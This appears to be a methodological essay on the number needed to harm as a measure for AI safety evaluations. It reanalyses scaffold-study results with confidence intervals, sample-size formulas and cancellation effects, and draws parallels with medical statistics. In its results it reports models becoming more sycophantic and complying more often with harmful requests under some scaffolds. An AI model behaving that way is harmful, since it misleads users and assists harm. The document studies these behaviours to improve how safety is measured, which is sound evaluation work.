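*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 medical cases based on real consultations in which a general physician asked a specialist for advice. Its main results are harm rates and a weighted score rather than an NNH. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, following the system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%.

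The number needed to harm or benefit calculated from these rates depends heavily on the baseline. Choosing the worst system over the best adds 21.7 pp of potential severe harm, an NNH of about 5. Compared with doing nothing, the worst system reduces potential harm by 12.4 pp, a number needed to benefit of about 8. A hospital choosing between products needs the first comparison, but doctors with no specialist to ask may care more about the second.

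Wu and colleagues use a severity-weighted F1 score as their primary measure. It combines the share of a system's recommendations that experts consider appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the system recommends, and it weights severe errors more heavily than mild ones. Unlike the NNH in Gringras's study, the F1 score reflects differences in severity, but a change in it does not convert into an NNH because the score is not a share of cases that went wrong.

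## Why does it become unstable when the difference is small?

In Gringras's study, each condition has about 15,000 scored answers, so 30 answers are 0.2 percentage points. If map-reduce had produced 30 more or 30 fewer unsafe answers, its NNH would have stayed between 13 and 14. ReAct's NNH, which was 133, would have fallen to about 105 with 30 more unsafe answers or risen to about 182 with 30 fewer. NNH is 1 divided by the drop in safety, so when the drop is close to zero, as ReAct's is, a small change in it changes NNH a lot.

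The table shows the effect for drops of several sizes. The last two columns give the NNH if the measured drop were 0.2 pp larger or smaller.

| Drop | NNH | If 0.2 pp larger | If 0.2 pp smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 10 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 pp | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 pp | 50 | 45 | 56 |
| 1 pp | 100 | 83 | 125 |
| 0.5 pp | 200 | 143 | 333 |
| 0.1 pp | 1,000 | 333 | 1,000 to benefit |

In the last row, the smaller drop is actually a gain of 0.1 pp, which is a benefit rather than a harm. A drop of 0.1 pp and a gain of 0.1 pp are almost the same result, but they are far apart on the NNH scale. As the drop approaches zero, the NNH grows without limit, and once the drop becomes a small gain, the result is a very large number needed to benefit.

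Most of the NNH scale also covers differences that few benchmarks can measure. Drops of 2 pp or more give an NNH between 1 and 50, while smaller drops take up everything from 50 to infinity.

### How the error grows

The derivative of 1/D is −1/D². If D rises by a small amount δ, the NNH therefore falls by about δ/D². Using the standard error of D as the typical size of δ gives

SE(NNH) ≈ SE(D)/D².

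A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing the width of each published interval by 3.92 gives SE(D). For map-reduce, the interval of 6.4 to 8.1 pp gives a standard error of 0.43 pp, and SE(NNH) is 0.0043/0.073², or about 0.8. For ReAct, the interval of 0.2 to 1.2 pp gives 0.255 pp, and SE(NNH) is 0.00255/0.0075², or about 45. The standard error of NNH is more than 50 times as large for ReAct as for map-reduce, even though ReAct's drop has the smaller standard error.

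Dividing both sides of the formula by the NNH gives SE(NNH)/NNH ≈ SE(D)/D. The relative error is therefore about the same on both scales, at 6% for map-reduce and 34% for ReAct. ReAct's drop was already poorly measured relative to its size, but this is easier to notice in an NNH of 133 with a standard error of 45 than in a drop of 0.75 pp with a standard error of about 0.25 pp.

This formula works only when D is many standard errors from zero. For map-reduce, going 1.96 standard errors either side of the NNH gives 12 to 15, which is nearly right. For ReAct, the same calculation gives 45 to 221. An NNH of 45 would mean a drop of 2.2 pp, almost twice the largest drop in ReAct's interval.

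### Inverting the interval

A better method is to invert the limits of D's interval. *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers* (Hildebrandt, Bender and colleagues, 2006) applies this method to several epidemiological measures that are reciprocals, including the equivalent of the number needed to treat. For map-reduce, the method gives an NNH of 14 with an interval of 12 to 16. For ReAct, it gives an NNH of 133 with an interval of 83 to 500, so the lower limit is 50 below the estimate and the upper limit is 367 above it.

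The upper limit is always the less stable one because it is calculated from the end of D's interval nearest zero. Hildebrandt, Bender and colleagues calculated the average number of people with a disease per case attributable to smoking. A British study of deaths from heart disease gave 6.5, with an interval of 3.8 to 20.4, and a Japanese study of strokes gave 6.7, with an interval of 3.8 to 27.3. The upper limits differ by about 7, but they correspond to smoking causing 4.9% and 3.7% of cases, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points.

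ReAct's interval of 83 to 500 comes from resampling items, which accounts for the pairing. The unpaired interval runs from 1.7 pp worse to 0.2 pp better, so it contains zero. Simply inverting those limits would give −500 to 59. That range includes 10, a far larger harm than the data support, and excludes the estimate of 133.

To see what the interval should be, start at the harmful end and let the drop shrink:

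| Change in safety | Number needed |
|---|---|
| 1.7 pp worse | 59 to harm |
| 1 pp worse | 100 to harm |
| 0.1 pp worse | 1,000 to harm |
| None | Not finite |
| 0.1 pp better | 1,000 to benefit |
| 0.2 pp better | 500 to benefit |

The interval has two separate pieces, one containing every NNH of 59 or more and the other every number needed to benefit of 500 or more. Bailey-Classen and colleagues write such intervals as two ranges, from minus infinity to the negative limit and from the positive limit to infinity. The values between these ranges represent large effects, harmful or beneficial, that the data rule out.

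Altman's 1998 notation joins the two pieces at infinity, using NNTH for harm and NNTB for benefit. ReAct's unpaired interval becomes "NNTH 59 to ∞ to NNTB 500". Root and Smeeth give a medical example from a trial of physiotherapy for sprained ankles. Physiotherapy raised the share of patients who recovered well by 6 percentage points, with an interval of −3 to 15. The number needed to treat was 16.7, with an interval of NNTH 33.3 to ∞ to NNTB 6.7.

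The notation can also express the Qwen3-30B results that were hard to convert earlier. With 4 active experts, the interval for the drop was −0.04 to 2.58 pp, which becomes NNTH 39 to ∞ to NNTB 2,700 when calculated from the unrounded limits. The bootstrap interval of 0.00 to 2.54 pp becomes NNTH 39 to ∞. The lower limits differ by only 0.04 pp, but the first interval includes benefit and the second stops at no effect. With 6 experts, where the NNH was not finite, the interval is NNTH 170 to ∞ to NNTB 170, so the result is compatible with one extra harmful response in every 170.

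The method used to calculate the limit nearest zero matters because so much depends on that limit. Hildebrandt, Bender and colleagues consider the usual normal approximation adequate for large samples with risks not close to 0 or 1, and recommend other methods for small samples. Qwen3-30B's baseline rate of harmful responses was 1.3%, which is close to 0. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* avoids the normal approximation because the approximation often gives intervals that are too narrow.

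Even specialists can make mistakes with this notation. For a trial called NeoSphere, *Strengths and pitfalls* gives a three-year number needed to treat of 13 with an interval of "−6 to ∞ to 66". The positive part of that interval starts at 66, so it excludes the estimate of 13. The 6 and the 66 were probably swapped. An interval of −66 to ∞ to 6 corresponds to a difference of −1.5 to 16.7 pp, whose midpoint, 7.6 pp, gives a number needed to treat of 13.

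*Reduction in number to treat versus number needed to treat*, which proposes a replacement measure, also notes that intervals with infinity in the middle often cause confusion. Many researchers leave the interval out. In *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes*, Hildebrandt, Vervölgyi and Bender (2009) found 62 trial reports in four leading medical journals that gave a number needed to treat, but only 21 included an interval for it. They suspect the awkward scale is one reason, but they don't accept it as an excuse because the methods are well documented.

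One of those trials reported that doctors would need to treat 40 patients to prevent one cardiovascular event, without giving an interval. It calculated this number from simple proportions, although it followed patients for different lengths of time. When Hildebrandt, Vervölgyi and Bender recalculated the result from the trial's survival curves, the difference in risk fell from about 2.5 to 1.75 percentage points and the number needed to treat rose to 57. The interval ran from NNTB 24 through ∞ to NNTH 157, so the trial was compatible with harm, which readers could not have known from the original report.

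### No average to settle on

If an evaluator repeated a test many times with fresh items of the same kind, the average drop would converge to the true drop, but the average NNH would not converge to any value.

One reason is that b and c can be equal by chance, which makes D zero and the NNH infinite. If the true flip rates for Qwen3-30B with 4 experts were the observed 8 and 2 in 472, b and c would be equal in about one repeat in 50. A single infinite value makes the average NNH across repeats infinite too.

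Even without the zeros, the mean NNH is undefined if D follows a normal distribution, as the usual intervals assume. A drop between 0.01 and 0.1 pp is then about ten times as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01 pp, but the NNHs in the second range are ten times as large, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold smaller range does too, so the total grows without limit. If f(x) is the probability density of D, the integral of f(x)/x diverges near zero whenever f(0) is above zero. Small gains contribute an equally unlimited negative total, and the sum of the two is undefined. The variance involves 1/x², which grows even faster near zero.

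The formula for SE(NNH) is still useful when estimated differences near zero are too rare to occur in practice. The estimated difference is about 17 standard errors from zero for map-reduce and about three for ReAct.

The NNH is also biased upwards, even when every measured drop is well above zero. Suppose the true drop is 1 pp, so the true NNH is 100, and two tests measure drops of 0.5 and 1.5 pp. The drops average 1 pp, but the NNHs are 200 and 67, which average 133. Because 1/D is steeper closer to zero, underestimating the drop raises the NNH more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If results near zero are ignored, the average NNH is too high by a fraction of about SE(D)²/D², which makes a change look safer than it is. This fraction is 0.4% for map-reduce and 12% for ReAct.

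Anyone combining several results should therefore average the drops first and then take the reciprocal once. Hildebrandt, Vervölgyi and Bender take a similar position. They accept the mathematical objections to the number needed to treat, but argue that these "lose their importance" when the number is used only to explain results to patients and not for statistical computation.

### Exclusions, versions and rounding

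Changing which models are included moves a large NNH much more than a small one. Leaving Claude Opus 4.6 out of Gringras's results reduced the map-reduce drop by 1.7 pp and raised its NNH by 4. The multi-agent drop fell by less than 0.1 pp, but its NNH rose by 14, from 119 to 133. The ReAct drop fell by about 0.25 pp, and its NNH rose by nearly 70, from 133. The contrast is less extreme in relative terms, since map-reduce lost about a quarter of its drop and ReAct lost a third. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro instead cut ReAct's drop to 0.4 pp, for an NNH of about 250. Gemini's loss in that scaffold came from answers the scoring program could not read, so whether ReAct's NNH is 133 or 250 partly depends on how the scaffold's output is parsed.

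Other analysis choices can even reverse a small effect. Map-reduce differed significantly from direct calls in all 18 repeated analyses, compared with 15 for the multi-agent scaffold and 12 for ReAct. Gringras also ran a wider, exploratory set of 384 analyses on five models. In 74.2% of those analyses, the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety, which would turn its NNH of 119 into a number needed to benefit. Map-reduce still lowered the odds of a safe answer in 249 of the 256 analyses that included it.

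Revising the data had a similar effect. The March version of the study still included the 2,696 answers that the October version left out:

| Scaffold | March NNH | October NNH | Change in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 135 | 133 | about 0.01 pp |
| Multi-agent | 165 | 119 | about 0.23 pp |
| Map-reduce | 14 | 14 | less than 0.1 pp |

The safe rate for direct calls rose from 72.8% to 75.9% between the versions, and the rate for map-reduce rose by the same amount, so the drop between them hardly changed. The multi-agent rate rose by slightly less. That small difference moved its NNH by 46 and reversed the order of the two milder scaffolds, so multi-agent looked safer than ReAct in March but less safe in October. Neither ranking was justified, because the two scaffolds' drops differ by about a tenth of a percentage point in both versions and each drop has a standard error of a quarter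 of a point or more.

Rounding alone can account for a difference of this size. Both drops are printed as 0.8 pp in October, so each could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 pp, which corresponds to an NNH between 118 and 133. For map-reduce, the same rounding leaves the NNH between 13.6 and 13.8. Rounding also affects the limits of an interval. ReAct's upper limit of 500 comes from a drop printed as 0.2 pp, so the unrounded limit could be anywhere from 400 to 667.

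An evaluator should calculate the NNH from the counts of flips, not from a printed percentage. Even then, with a standard error of 45, the last two digits of an NNH of 133 are almost meaningless.

### A margin of 2 pp is an NNH of 50

Gringras chose the equivalence margin of 2 pp as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. This margin corresponds to an NNH of 50, and the other margins in the plan, 1, 3 and 5 pp, correspond to NNHs of 100, 33 and 20.

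Gringras uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference of 2 pp or more, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they rule out zero difference. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a drop that large and one against a gain that large, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 pp.

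A drop can therefore be statistically significant and still count as equivalent. ReAct's p-value is 0.017 after correction for the three scaffold comparisons, so the drop is probably real, but its whole interval is inside the margin. The multi-agent scaffold has the same p-value and also counts as equivalent.

The equivalence result is much more stable than the NNH. The unpaired 90% interval for ReAct, from 1.6 pp worse to 0.1 pp better, includes zero but stays within the margin. The multi-agent scaffold's p-value crossed the usual significance threshold between March (0.066) and October (0.017), but the scaffold passed the equivalence test both times. On the NNH scale, the equivalence zone contains every NNH and every number needed to benefit above 50, so an interval like "NNTH 59 to ∞ to NNTB 500" fits inside it. An operator can't learn from the study whether ReAct's NNH on these benchmarks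 is 100 or 300, but the study gives good evidence that it is not below 50.

Results for single benchmarks show why a large number needed to harm or benefit means little without its interval. These intervals are at the 90% level, as the equivalence test requires:

| Comparison with direct calls | Drop | Number needed | Interval for the number | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct on BBQ | 0.21 pp (−0.31 to 0.72) | 476 to harm | NNTH 139 to ∞ to NNTB 323 | Yes |
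| Map-reduce on sycophancy | −0.24 pp (−2.07 to 1.54) | 417 to benefit | NNTH 65 to ∞ to NNTB 48 | No |
| ReAct on XSTest and OR-Bench | 5.24 pp (4.13 to 6.39) | 19 to harm | 16 to 24 | No |

The first two numbers look similar, and neither difference is statistically significant. But the first result is good evidence that any change is small, while the second is compatible with one extra unsafe answer in every 65. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks passed the equivalence test, so equivalence on the pooled results does not guarantee it on each benchmark.

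Passing the test does not make a change harmless either. At 10,000 queries a day, a drop just under 2 pp would mean almost 200 more unsafe answers daily, if the drop were the same on real queries as on the benchmark. As Gringras acknowledges, the margin also matters more when the baseline safety rate is high. If 98% of answers are safe, losing 2 pp doubles the number of unsafe ones. A 2 pp margin would be far too wide for a test of seriously harmful responses, such as the one on Qwen3-30B.

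Reporting an NNH only when the drop is significant also exaggerates small harms. With ReAct's standard error of 0.255 pp, a drop has to exceed about 0.5 pp to be significant, even before any correction for multiple comparisons, so no NNH above 200 would be reported. If a scaffold's true NNH were 400, every published estimate would make the harm look at least twice as large as it is.

### How many items a usable NNH needs

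An evaluator can work out in advance how large a test has to be. A reasonable target is for the upper limit of the interval to be no more than twice the estimate, so that an NNH of 100 comes with an upper limit of 200 at most. That limit is the reciprocal of D − 1.96 SE(D), so the requirement is

1/(D − 1.96 SE) ≤ 2/D.

Rearranging gives 1.96 SE ≤ D/2, or SE ≤ D/3.92. In the paired standard error, the D² term is tiny when D is small, which leaves SE² ≈ F/n, where F = (b + c)/n is the share of items that flip in either direction. Substituting this gives

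n ≥ 15.4 × F/D².

If 10% of items flip and the drop is 1 percentage point, the test needs about 15,400 items (15.4 × 0.1/0.0001). About 1,540 of them would flip, roughly 847 towards unsafe answers and 693 towards safe ones. The NNH would be 100, with an interval of 67 to 200.

The share of flips varies between studies. In Gringras's comparisons of scaffolds with direct calls, 14.8% of 46,354 pairs flipped, counting the test of factual knowledge but not the sycophancy items. The table gives the number of items for both shares:

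| Drop | NNH | Items needed, 10% flips | Items needed, 14.8% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 20 | 600 | 900 |
| 2 pp | 50 | 3,800 | 5,700 |
| 1 pp | 100 | 15,400 | 22,700 |
| 0.5 pp | 200 | 61,500 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 pp | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 2.3 million |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of items needed. That number falls in direct proportion to the share of items that flip, so an evaluator can reduce it by removing flips that are only noise, such as those from random variation between runs. Only 2.1% of prompts flipped for Qwen3-30B with 4 experts, but with a drop of 1.27 percentage points, meeting the target would still take about 2,000 prompts, and the test had 472.

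The target is much stricter than statistical significance. A drop that just reaches significance is 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the upper limit of its NNH is infinite. For that limit to be twice the estimate, the drop must be 3.92 standard errors from zero, which requires four times as many items. This assumes that the measured drop equals the expected one, but about half of all tests will measure a smaller drop and miss the target. For an 80% chance of meeting it, the 15.4 in the formula becomes about 22.7.

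Most safety benchmarks are far smaller than this. With 500 items and 10% flips, the smallest drop that meets the target is about 5.5 pp, an NNH of 18. Gringras's power calculation, which ignores pairing, gives a similar figure. It found that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 pp, an NNH of 17, for one model on one 500-item benchmark with a baseline of 90%. For one model answering all 2,617 items, again with 10% flips, the smallest drop that meets the target is 2.4 pp, an NNH of 41.

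Pooling the six models increases precision, but ReAct's upper limit of 500 is still almost four times its estimate of 133. If the drop stayed at 0.75 percentage points, bringing that limit down to twice the estimate would take about 1.8 times as many items, or roughly 4,700 per model.

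## What can cancel out inside one number?

A scaffold that makes 300 safe answers unsafe and 300 unsafe answers safe has the same NNH as one that changes nothing. Averaging over benchmarks or models can also hide changes, because a loss on one can offset a gain on another. Both kinds of cancellation occur in the scaffold study, including in results that appear to show no effect.

### Items that flip in opposite directions

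Map-reduce seems to make almost no difference on the sycophancy items. Gringras split 2,473 pairs of answers, including the 945 in the earlier McNemar test, by whether the scaffold's sub-questions mentioned the user's views. The last row of the table combines the two groups.

| Sub-questions mention the user's views? | Pairs | Became safe | Became unsafe | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,528 | 241 | 176 | 24 to benefit |
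| Yes | 945 | 95 | 154 | 16 to harm |
| All pairs | 2,473 | 336 | 330 | 412 to benefit |

The net gain is six safe answers in 2,473 pairs, which gives a number needed to benefit of 2,473/6, or about 412. (Dividing 1 by the rounded gain of 0.24 pp gives 417.) But in 330 pairs, or one in 7.5, the direct answer resisted the user's pressure and the answer from the map-reduce scaffold gave way to it. Only about a third of the direct answers were safe, so these 330 losses are roughly 40% of them. Map-reduce gained about as many safe answers on other items.

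Map-reduce made the models less sycophantic when its sub-questions left out the user's views and more sycophantic when they included them, so these two groups also offset each other. Including the views may not have caused the harm, because the model wrote the sub-questions itself and may have included the views more often on items where it was already likely to give in to the user.

An operator who cares only about the total number of unsafe answers can ignore these flips. They matter more to users, because the people who now get a sycophantic answer are not the ones who stopped getting one. They also matter to a developer who has built filters or warnings around the model's known failures, because 330 of the failures are new.

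The test of factual knowledge about AI has even more flips. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the 3,000 pairs changed between right and wrong, the highest share on any benchmark in the study, yet accuracy fell by only 0.8 pp. Since b + c is 30.9% and b − c is 0.8%, about 15.9% of pairs went from right to wrong (b) and about 15.1% went from wrong to right (c). The equivalent of the NNH is 125, even though roughly one answer in six went from right to wrong.

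One model's gain offset part of the other models' losses. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.8 pp on this test under map-reduce, so the other five models must have lost about 3 pp on average for the overall result to be a loss of 0.8 pp.

### The assumption that nobody moves the other way

A drug that helps 15 patients in 100 and harms 10 has a number needed to treat of 20, the same as a drug that helps 5 in 100 and harms nobody. People often take a number needed to treat of 20 to mean that the drug helps one patient in 20 and does nothing for the other 19, which is true only if the drug harms nobody. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity.

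Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The average effect is zero in both cases, so an ordinary trial can't distinguish them, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug for pain relief would want to know which is true.

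Because each patient gets only one of the treatments, the trial estimates how many patients do well in each condition, a + b and a + c, but not the four counts in the paired table. These totals only put limits on b, the number made worse. It can't be larger than the number who do well in the baseline condition or the number who do badly in the changed condition, and it can't be smaller than b − c, because c can't be negative.

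The pooled safe rates of 75.9% and 68.6% would mean that map-reduce made between 7.3% and 31.4% of answers unsafe, or between one in 14 and one in three. The NNH of 14 therefore corresponds to the most favourable case, in which map-reduce never turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. For sycophancy, the limits would be 0% and 33.8%, while the paired results give 13.3%.

A larger trial would not narrow these limits. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited trial data can't establish the share harmed except in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under one of the treatments. Kallus therefore argues that a change with no average effect can't be called harmless. Recording more about each person helps narrow the limits, because they can be calculated within each subgroup and then combined. *Estimation of Treatment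 Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, dividing people into four suitable groups is enough to get the tightest possible limits.

Data from outside the trial can sometimes settle the question. In another of Mueller and Pearl's invented examples, 49% of men survive a disease if a trial assigns them a drug and 21% survive if it doesn't. The results for women are the same, so the number needed to treat is about 4 for both. A survey then finds that 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug.

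If no men took the drug, 21% would survive, so the drug must save at least 49% of men (70 − 21). It can't save more than 49%, because that is the share who survive on it, so it saves exactly 49%. Since the net gain is 28 percentage points, the drug must also kill 21%. The survey results for women are different, and the same kind of reasoning shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

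Evaluators of language models rarely need to infer b and c this way, because paired results let them count both directly. The assumption that all changes go in one direction is false for the sycophancy results.

### Flips that come from chance

Some flips would happen even if the scaffold had no effect, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering an item safely in either condition. The chance that one answer is safe and the other unsafe is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In a benchmark of such items, 18% would flip, about half in each direction, and the true drop in safety would be zero.

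Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Answers can still vary because servers process many requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

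Gringras used a temperature of 0 for every model except GPT-5.2, which doesn't allow users to set it. The study doesn't report how often the direct answers flipped when repeated, so we can't tell how many of the 666 sycophancy flips were due to chance.

To find out, an evaluator can run each condition twice. Let p₀ be an item's chance of a safe answer in the baseline condition and p₁ its chance in the changed condition. If the runs are independent, then on average

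flip rate between conditions = ½ × (flip rate between two baseline runs + flip rate between two changed runs) + average of (p₁ − p₀)².

The last term is the part that chance can't explain. Suppose two direct runs disagreed on 10% of the sycophancy pairs, and so did two map-reduce runs. The flip rate between conditions was 26.9%, so 16.9 percentage points would remain. Map-reduce would then have affected 16.9% of the pairs if it turned every affected answer from certainly safe to certainly unsafe, or the reverse, and more if it only changed the odds.

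Repeating only the baseline takes fewer runs and gives a rough estimate of run-to-run variation, but it assumes that the scaffold is no more variable than the bare model. That is doubtful for map-reduce, where a small difference in the first call can change everything that follows.

The little evidence available suggests that variation can be small. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran their unmodified model, two of its responses flipped, or 0.4%. However, that model refused nearly all the harmful requests, which left few borderline cases. Gringras had the AI judge score 10,870 replies to XSTest and OR-Bench a second time, and it changed its verdict on 187 of them, or 1.7%. That measures the judge's inconsistency but not the variation in the replies. Both figures are far below 26.9%, but they come from tests that aren't much like the sycophancy test.

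Chance can't explain all the sycophancy flips, because random flips should roughly balance within each model. Opus had 84 fewer safe answers under map-reduce than in direct calls, and Llama 4 had 94 more. Those two imbalances account for at least 178 of the 666 flips.

Random flips add about equally to b and c, so they don't bias the NNH. They do make it less precise, and because of them, "one in 7.5 became sycophantic" overstates the scaffold's effect.

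### Benchmarks that offset each other

The pooled NNHs for the three scaffolds combine four benchmarks with very different results:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 476 to harm | 13 to harm | 12 to harm |
| TruthfulQA | 159 to benefit | 24 to benefit | 5 to harm |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 19 to harm | 208 to harm | 15 to benefit |
| Sycophancy | 357 to benefit | 49 to benefit | 412 to benefit |

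The multi-agent scaffold made models considerably worse on BBQ and better on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. These effects partly cancel in its number needed to harm of 119, which makes the scaffold look as if it hardly matters. ReAct's 133 comes almost entirely from XSTest and OR-Bench, and its effects on the other three benchmarks are too small to distinguish from zero.

A single benchmark can contain opposite effects. On the half of BBQ where the text doesn't settle the question, the multi-agent scaffold raised the safe rate from 96.8% to 98.6%, a number needed to benefit of 56. On the other half, the rate fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, an NNH of 6. Combined, the two halves give an NNH of 13. The critic, which is prompted to look for bias, probably pushed the models towards "unknown" even when the text contained the answer.

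The gain from map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench is more worrying, because these benchmarks mix harmless requests with harmful ones. GPT-5.2 needlessly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests in direct calls but only 37.1% under map-reduce, a number needed to benefit of 5. Llama 4's refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, an NNH of 9. Most people would consider helping with a harmful request worse than refusing a harmless one, but the benchmark counts them equally and has three times as many harmless requests. A model could therefore become much more willing to help with harmful requests and still score better.

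The pooled NNH also depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Gringras's pooled rates count every answer equally, so TruthfulQA, with 817 items, counts for more than XSTest and OR-Bench, with 500, though nothing about safety justifies those proportions. The next table shows the NNH recalculated from the drops on each benchmark, using other weights. Only its first row appears in the paper.

| Weighting | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
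|---|---|---|---|
| Published pooled rates | 133 | 119 | 14 |
| Equal weight per answer | 117 | 124 | 13 |
| Equal weight per benchmark | 88 | 217 | 19 |
| Per answer, without BBQ | 87 | 43 to benefit | 14 |
| Per answer, without XSTest and OR-Bench | 439 to benefit | 113 | 9 |

The second row should match the first, but differs slightly because the drops on each benchmark include only items answered in both conditions. With equal weight per benchmark, ReAct looks more than twice as harmful as the multi-agent scaffold, although the published figures show the multi-agent scaffold as more harmful. Without BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold appears to improve safety. Map-reduce is harmful under all of these weightings, but its NNH ranges from 9 to 19.

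No way of weighting the benchmarks is correct in general. Giving each benchmark equal weight treats social bias and sycophancy as equally important, which is as arbitrary as weighting by number of items. An evaluator who wants a pooled figure should choose the weights for a stated reason and fix them before seeing the results.

The same cancellation affects another of the paper's headline results. Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. That 0.5% covers only a scaffold's average effect across benchmarks. Differences in its effect between benchmarks explain another 1.5%. The average can hide large effects, such as the 37.8 pp drop in DeepSeek's safe rate on TruthfulQA under map-reduce, an NNH of about 3.

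### Models that offset each other

An average over models has the same problem, and it matters more to a buyer because a buyer will usually deploy one model, not six. The table combines each model's results across all the benchmarks, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which has no sycophancy results.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 to harm | 77 to harm | 6 to harm |
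| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 to benefit | 167 to benefit | 7 to harm |
| GPT-5.2 | 125 to harm | 26 to harm | 14 to harm |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36 to harm | 26 to harm | 16 to harm |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 to harm | 500 to harm | 125 to benefit |
| Llama 4 | 42 to benefit | 26 to benefit | 111 to benefit |

The larger NNHs are very uncertain because each model was tested on at most about 2,600 items. Even so, the NNH of 14 for map-reduce describes only GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 well. It understates the harm to Opus and DeepSeek by about half, and it implies a large loss for Gemini and Llama 4, which had none. With the multi-agent scaffold, GPT-5.2's loss and Llama 4's gain are almost the same size, so an evaluator who tested only those two models and averaged their results would find almost no effect.

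The clearest disagreement is on sycophancy, where map-reduce lowered Opus's safe rate from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between them shrank from 38 points to less than 3. Their starting points partly explain this, since Llama 4 gave only 55 safe answers in direct calls and so had much more room to improve than to get worse.

The sub-questions may explain some of the rest. Opus mentioned the user's views in its sub-questions on 50.4% of items, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4, and both models were much more sycophantic on those items. Across the five models, those that mentioned the user's views more often tended to have worse changes in sycophancy. Gringras suggests that models that break a task down more thoroughly may carry over more of the user's opinions, but five models are too few to test this.

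### The same warning in medicine

When groups of patients face very different risks, an average number needed to treat may not describe any of them. Smeeth, Haines and Ebrahim (1999), in *Numbers needed to treat derived from meta-analyses*, looked at trials of programmes to reduce several risk factors at once in people who had already had a heart attack. They applied the same relative reduction in risk to the trials with the highest and lowest death rates. At the highest death rate, doctors would have to treat 2 patients for five years to prevent one death. At the lowest, they would have to treat 317.

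This can also happen within a single trial. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives an invented example in which a drug lowers everyone's risk by a quarter. The overall number needed to treat is 50, but it is 20 for patients at high risk and 100 for typical patients.

Smeeth and colleagues recommend pooling the relative reduction instead, then applying it to the risk of the patients in question. Like Cook and Sackett's shortcut, this works because relative reductions are often similar across groups of patients.

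The relative risk varied across Gringras's benchmarks. Map-reduce multiplied the risk of an unsafe answer by about 1.9 on BBQ and 2.2 on TruthfulQA, but by 0.7 on XSTest and OR-Bench, and left it almost unchanged on sycophancy. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the NNH for a new benchmark from its baseline safe rate and a single relative risk, and has to run the scaffold on that benchmark.

Pooling can also mislead when the groups differ in size. *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat* (Altman and Deeks, 2002) describes two trials of nicotine gum. In each trial, the gum raised the share of people who quit smoking by 6 pp. Adding up the patients as if they had all been in one trial gives a rise of only 3 pp, so the number needed to treat becomes 31 instead of 17. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The trials had different quit rates and different proportions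 of patients on the gum, so the combined figures partly compare one trial with the other.

Combining benchmarks could reverse a result if the mix of items differs between conditions. Suppose a scaffold lowers a model's safe rate from 95% to 90% on an easy benchmark and from 55% to 50% on a hard one, an NNH of 20 on both. The evaluator runs 500 items from each benchmark on the bare model but, to save money, runs 500 easy items and only 100 hard ones in the scaffold. The combined safe rate is 75% for the bare model and 83% for the scaffold, so the scaffold appears to have a number needed to benefit of 12.

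Gringras largely avoids this problem when comparing scaffolds, because almost every item has an answer under all four conditions. Comparisons between models are less reliable. In direct calls, Gemini has the highest overall safe rate, at 89.6%, and Opus has 85.2%. But Gemini's rate leaves out sycophancy, on which every other model did badly. On the three benchmarks that both models completed, Opus is ahead, with a safe rate of about 94%.

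### What a pooled figure is still good for

A pooled NNH can describe what happened on a particular set of tests. Across Gringras's models and benchmarks, map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 items, and that remains true however much the results differed between models or benchmarks. Altman and Deeks accept simple totals for this kind of description, but not as a basis for analysis.

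The pooled NNH can also alert a developer to changes after a scaffold update. If the developer runs the same models on the same items after every update, the pooling weights stay constant, so a sudden change in the NNH is a sign that something has happened. But the NNH could stay the same despite a loss on BBQ if a gain on TruthfulQA cancelled it out.

Comparing pooled NNHs from different studies is much riskier. Root and Smeeth warn against comparing numbers needed to treat from studies whose patients had different baseline risks. The same problem arises when two scaffolds are tested on different mixes of benchmarks. Judging by the table of weights, the mix alone could determine which scaffold looks safer.

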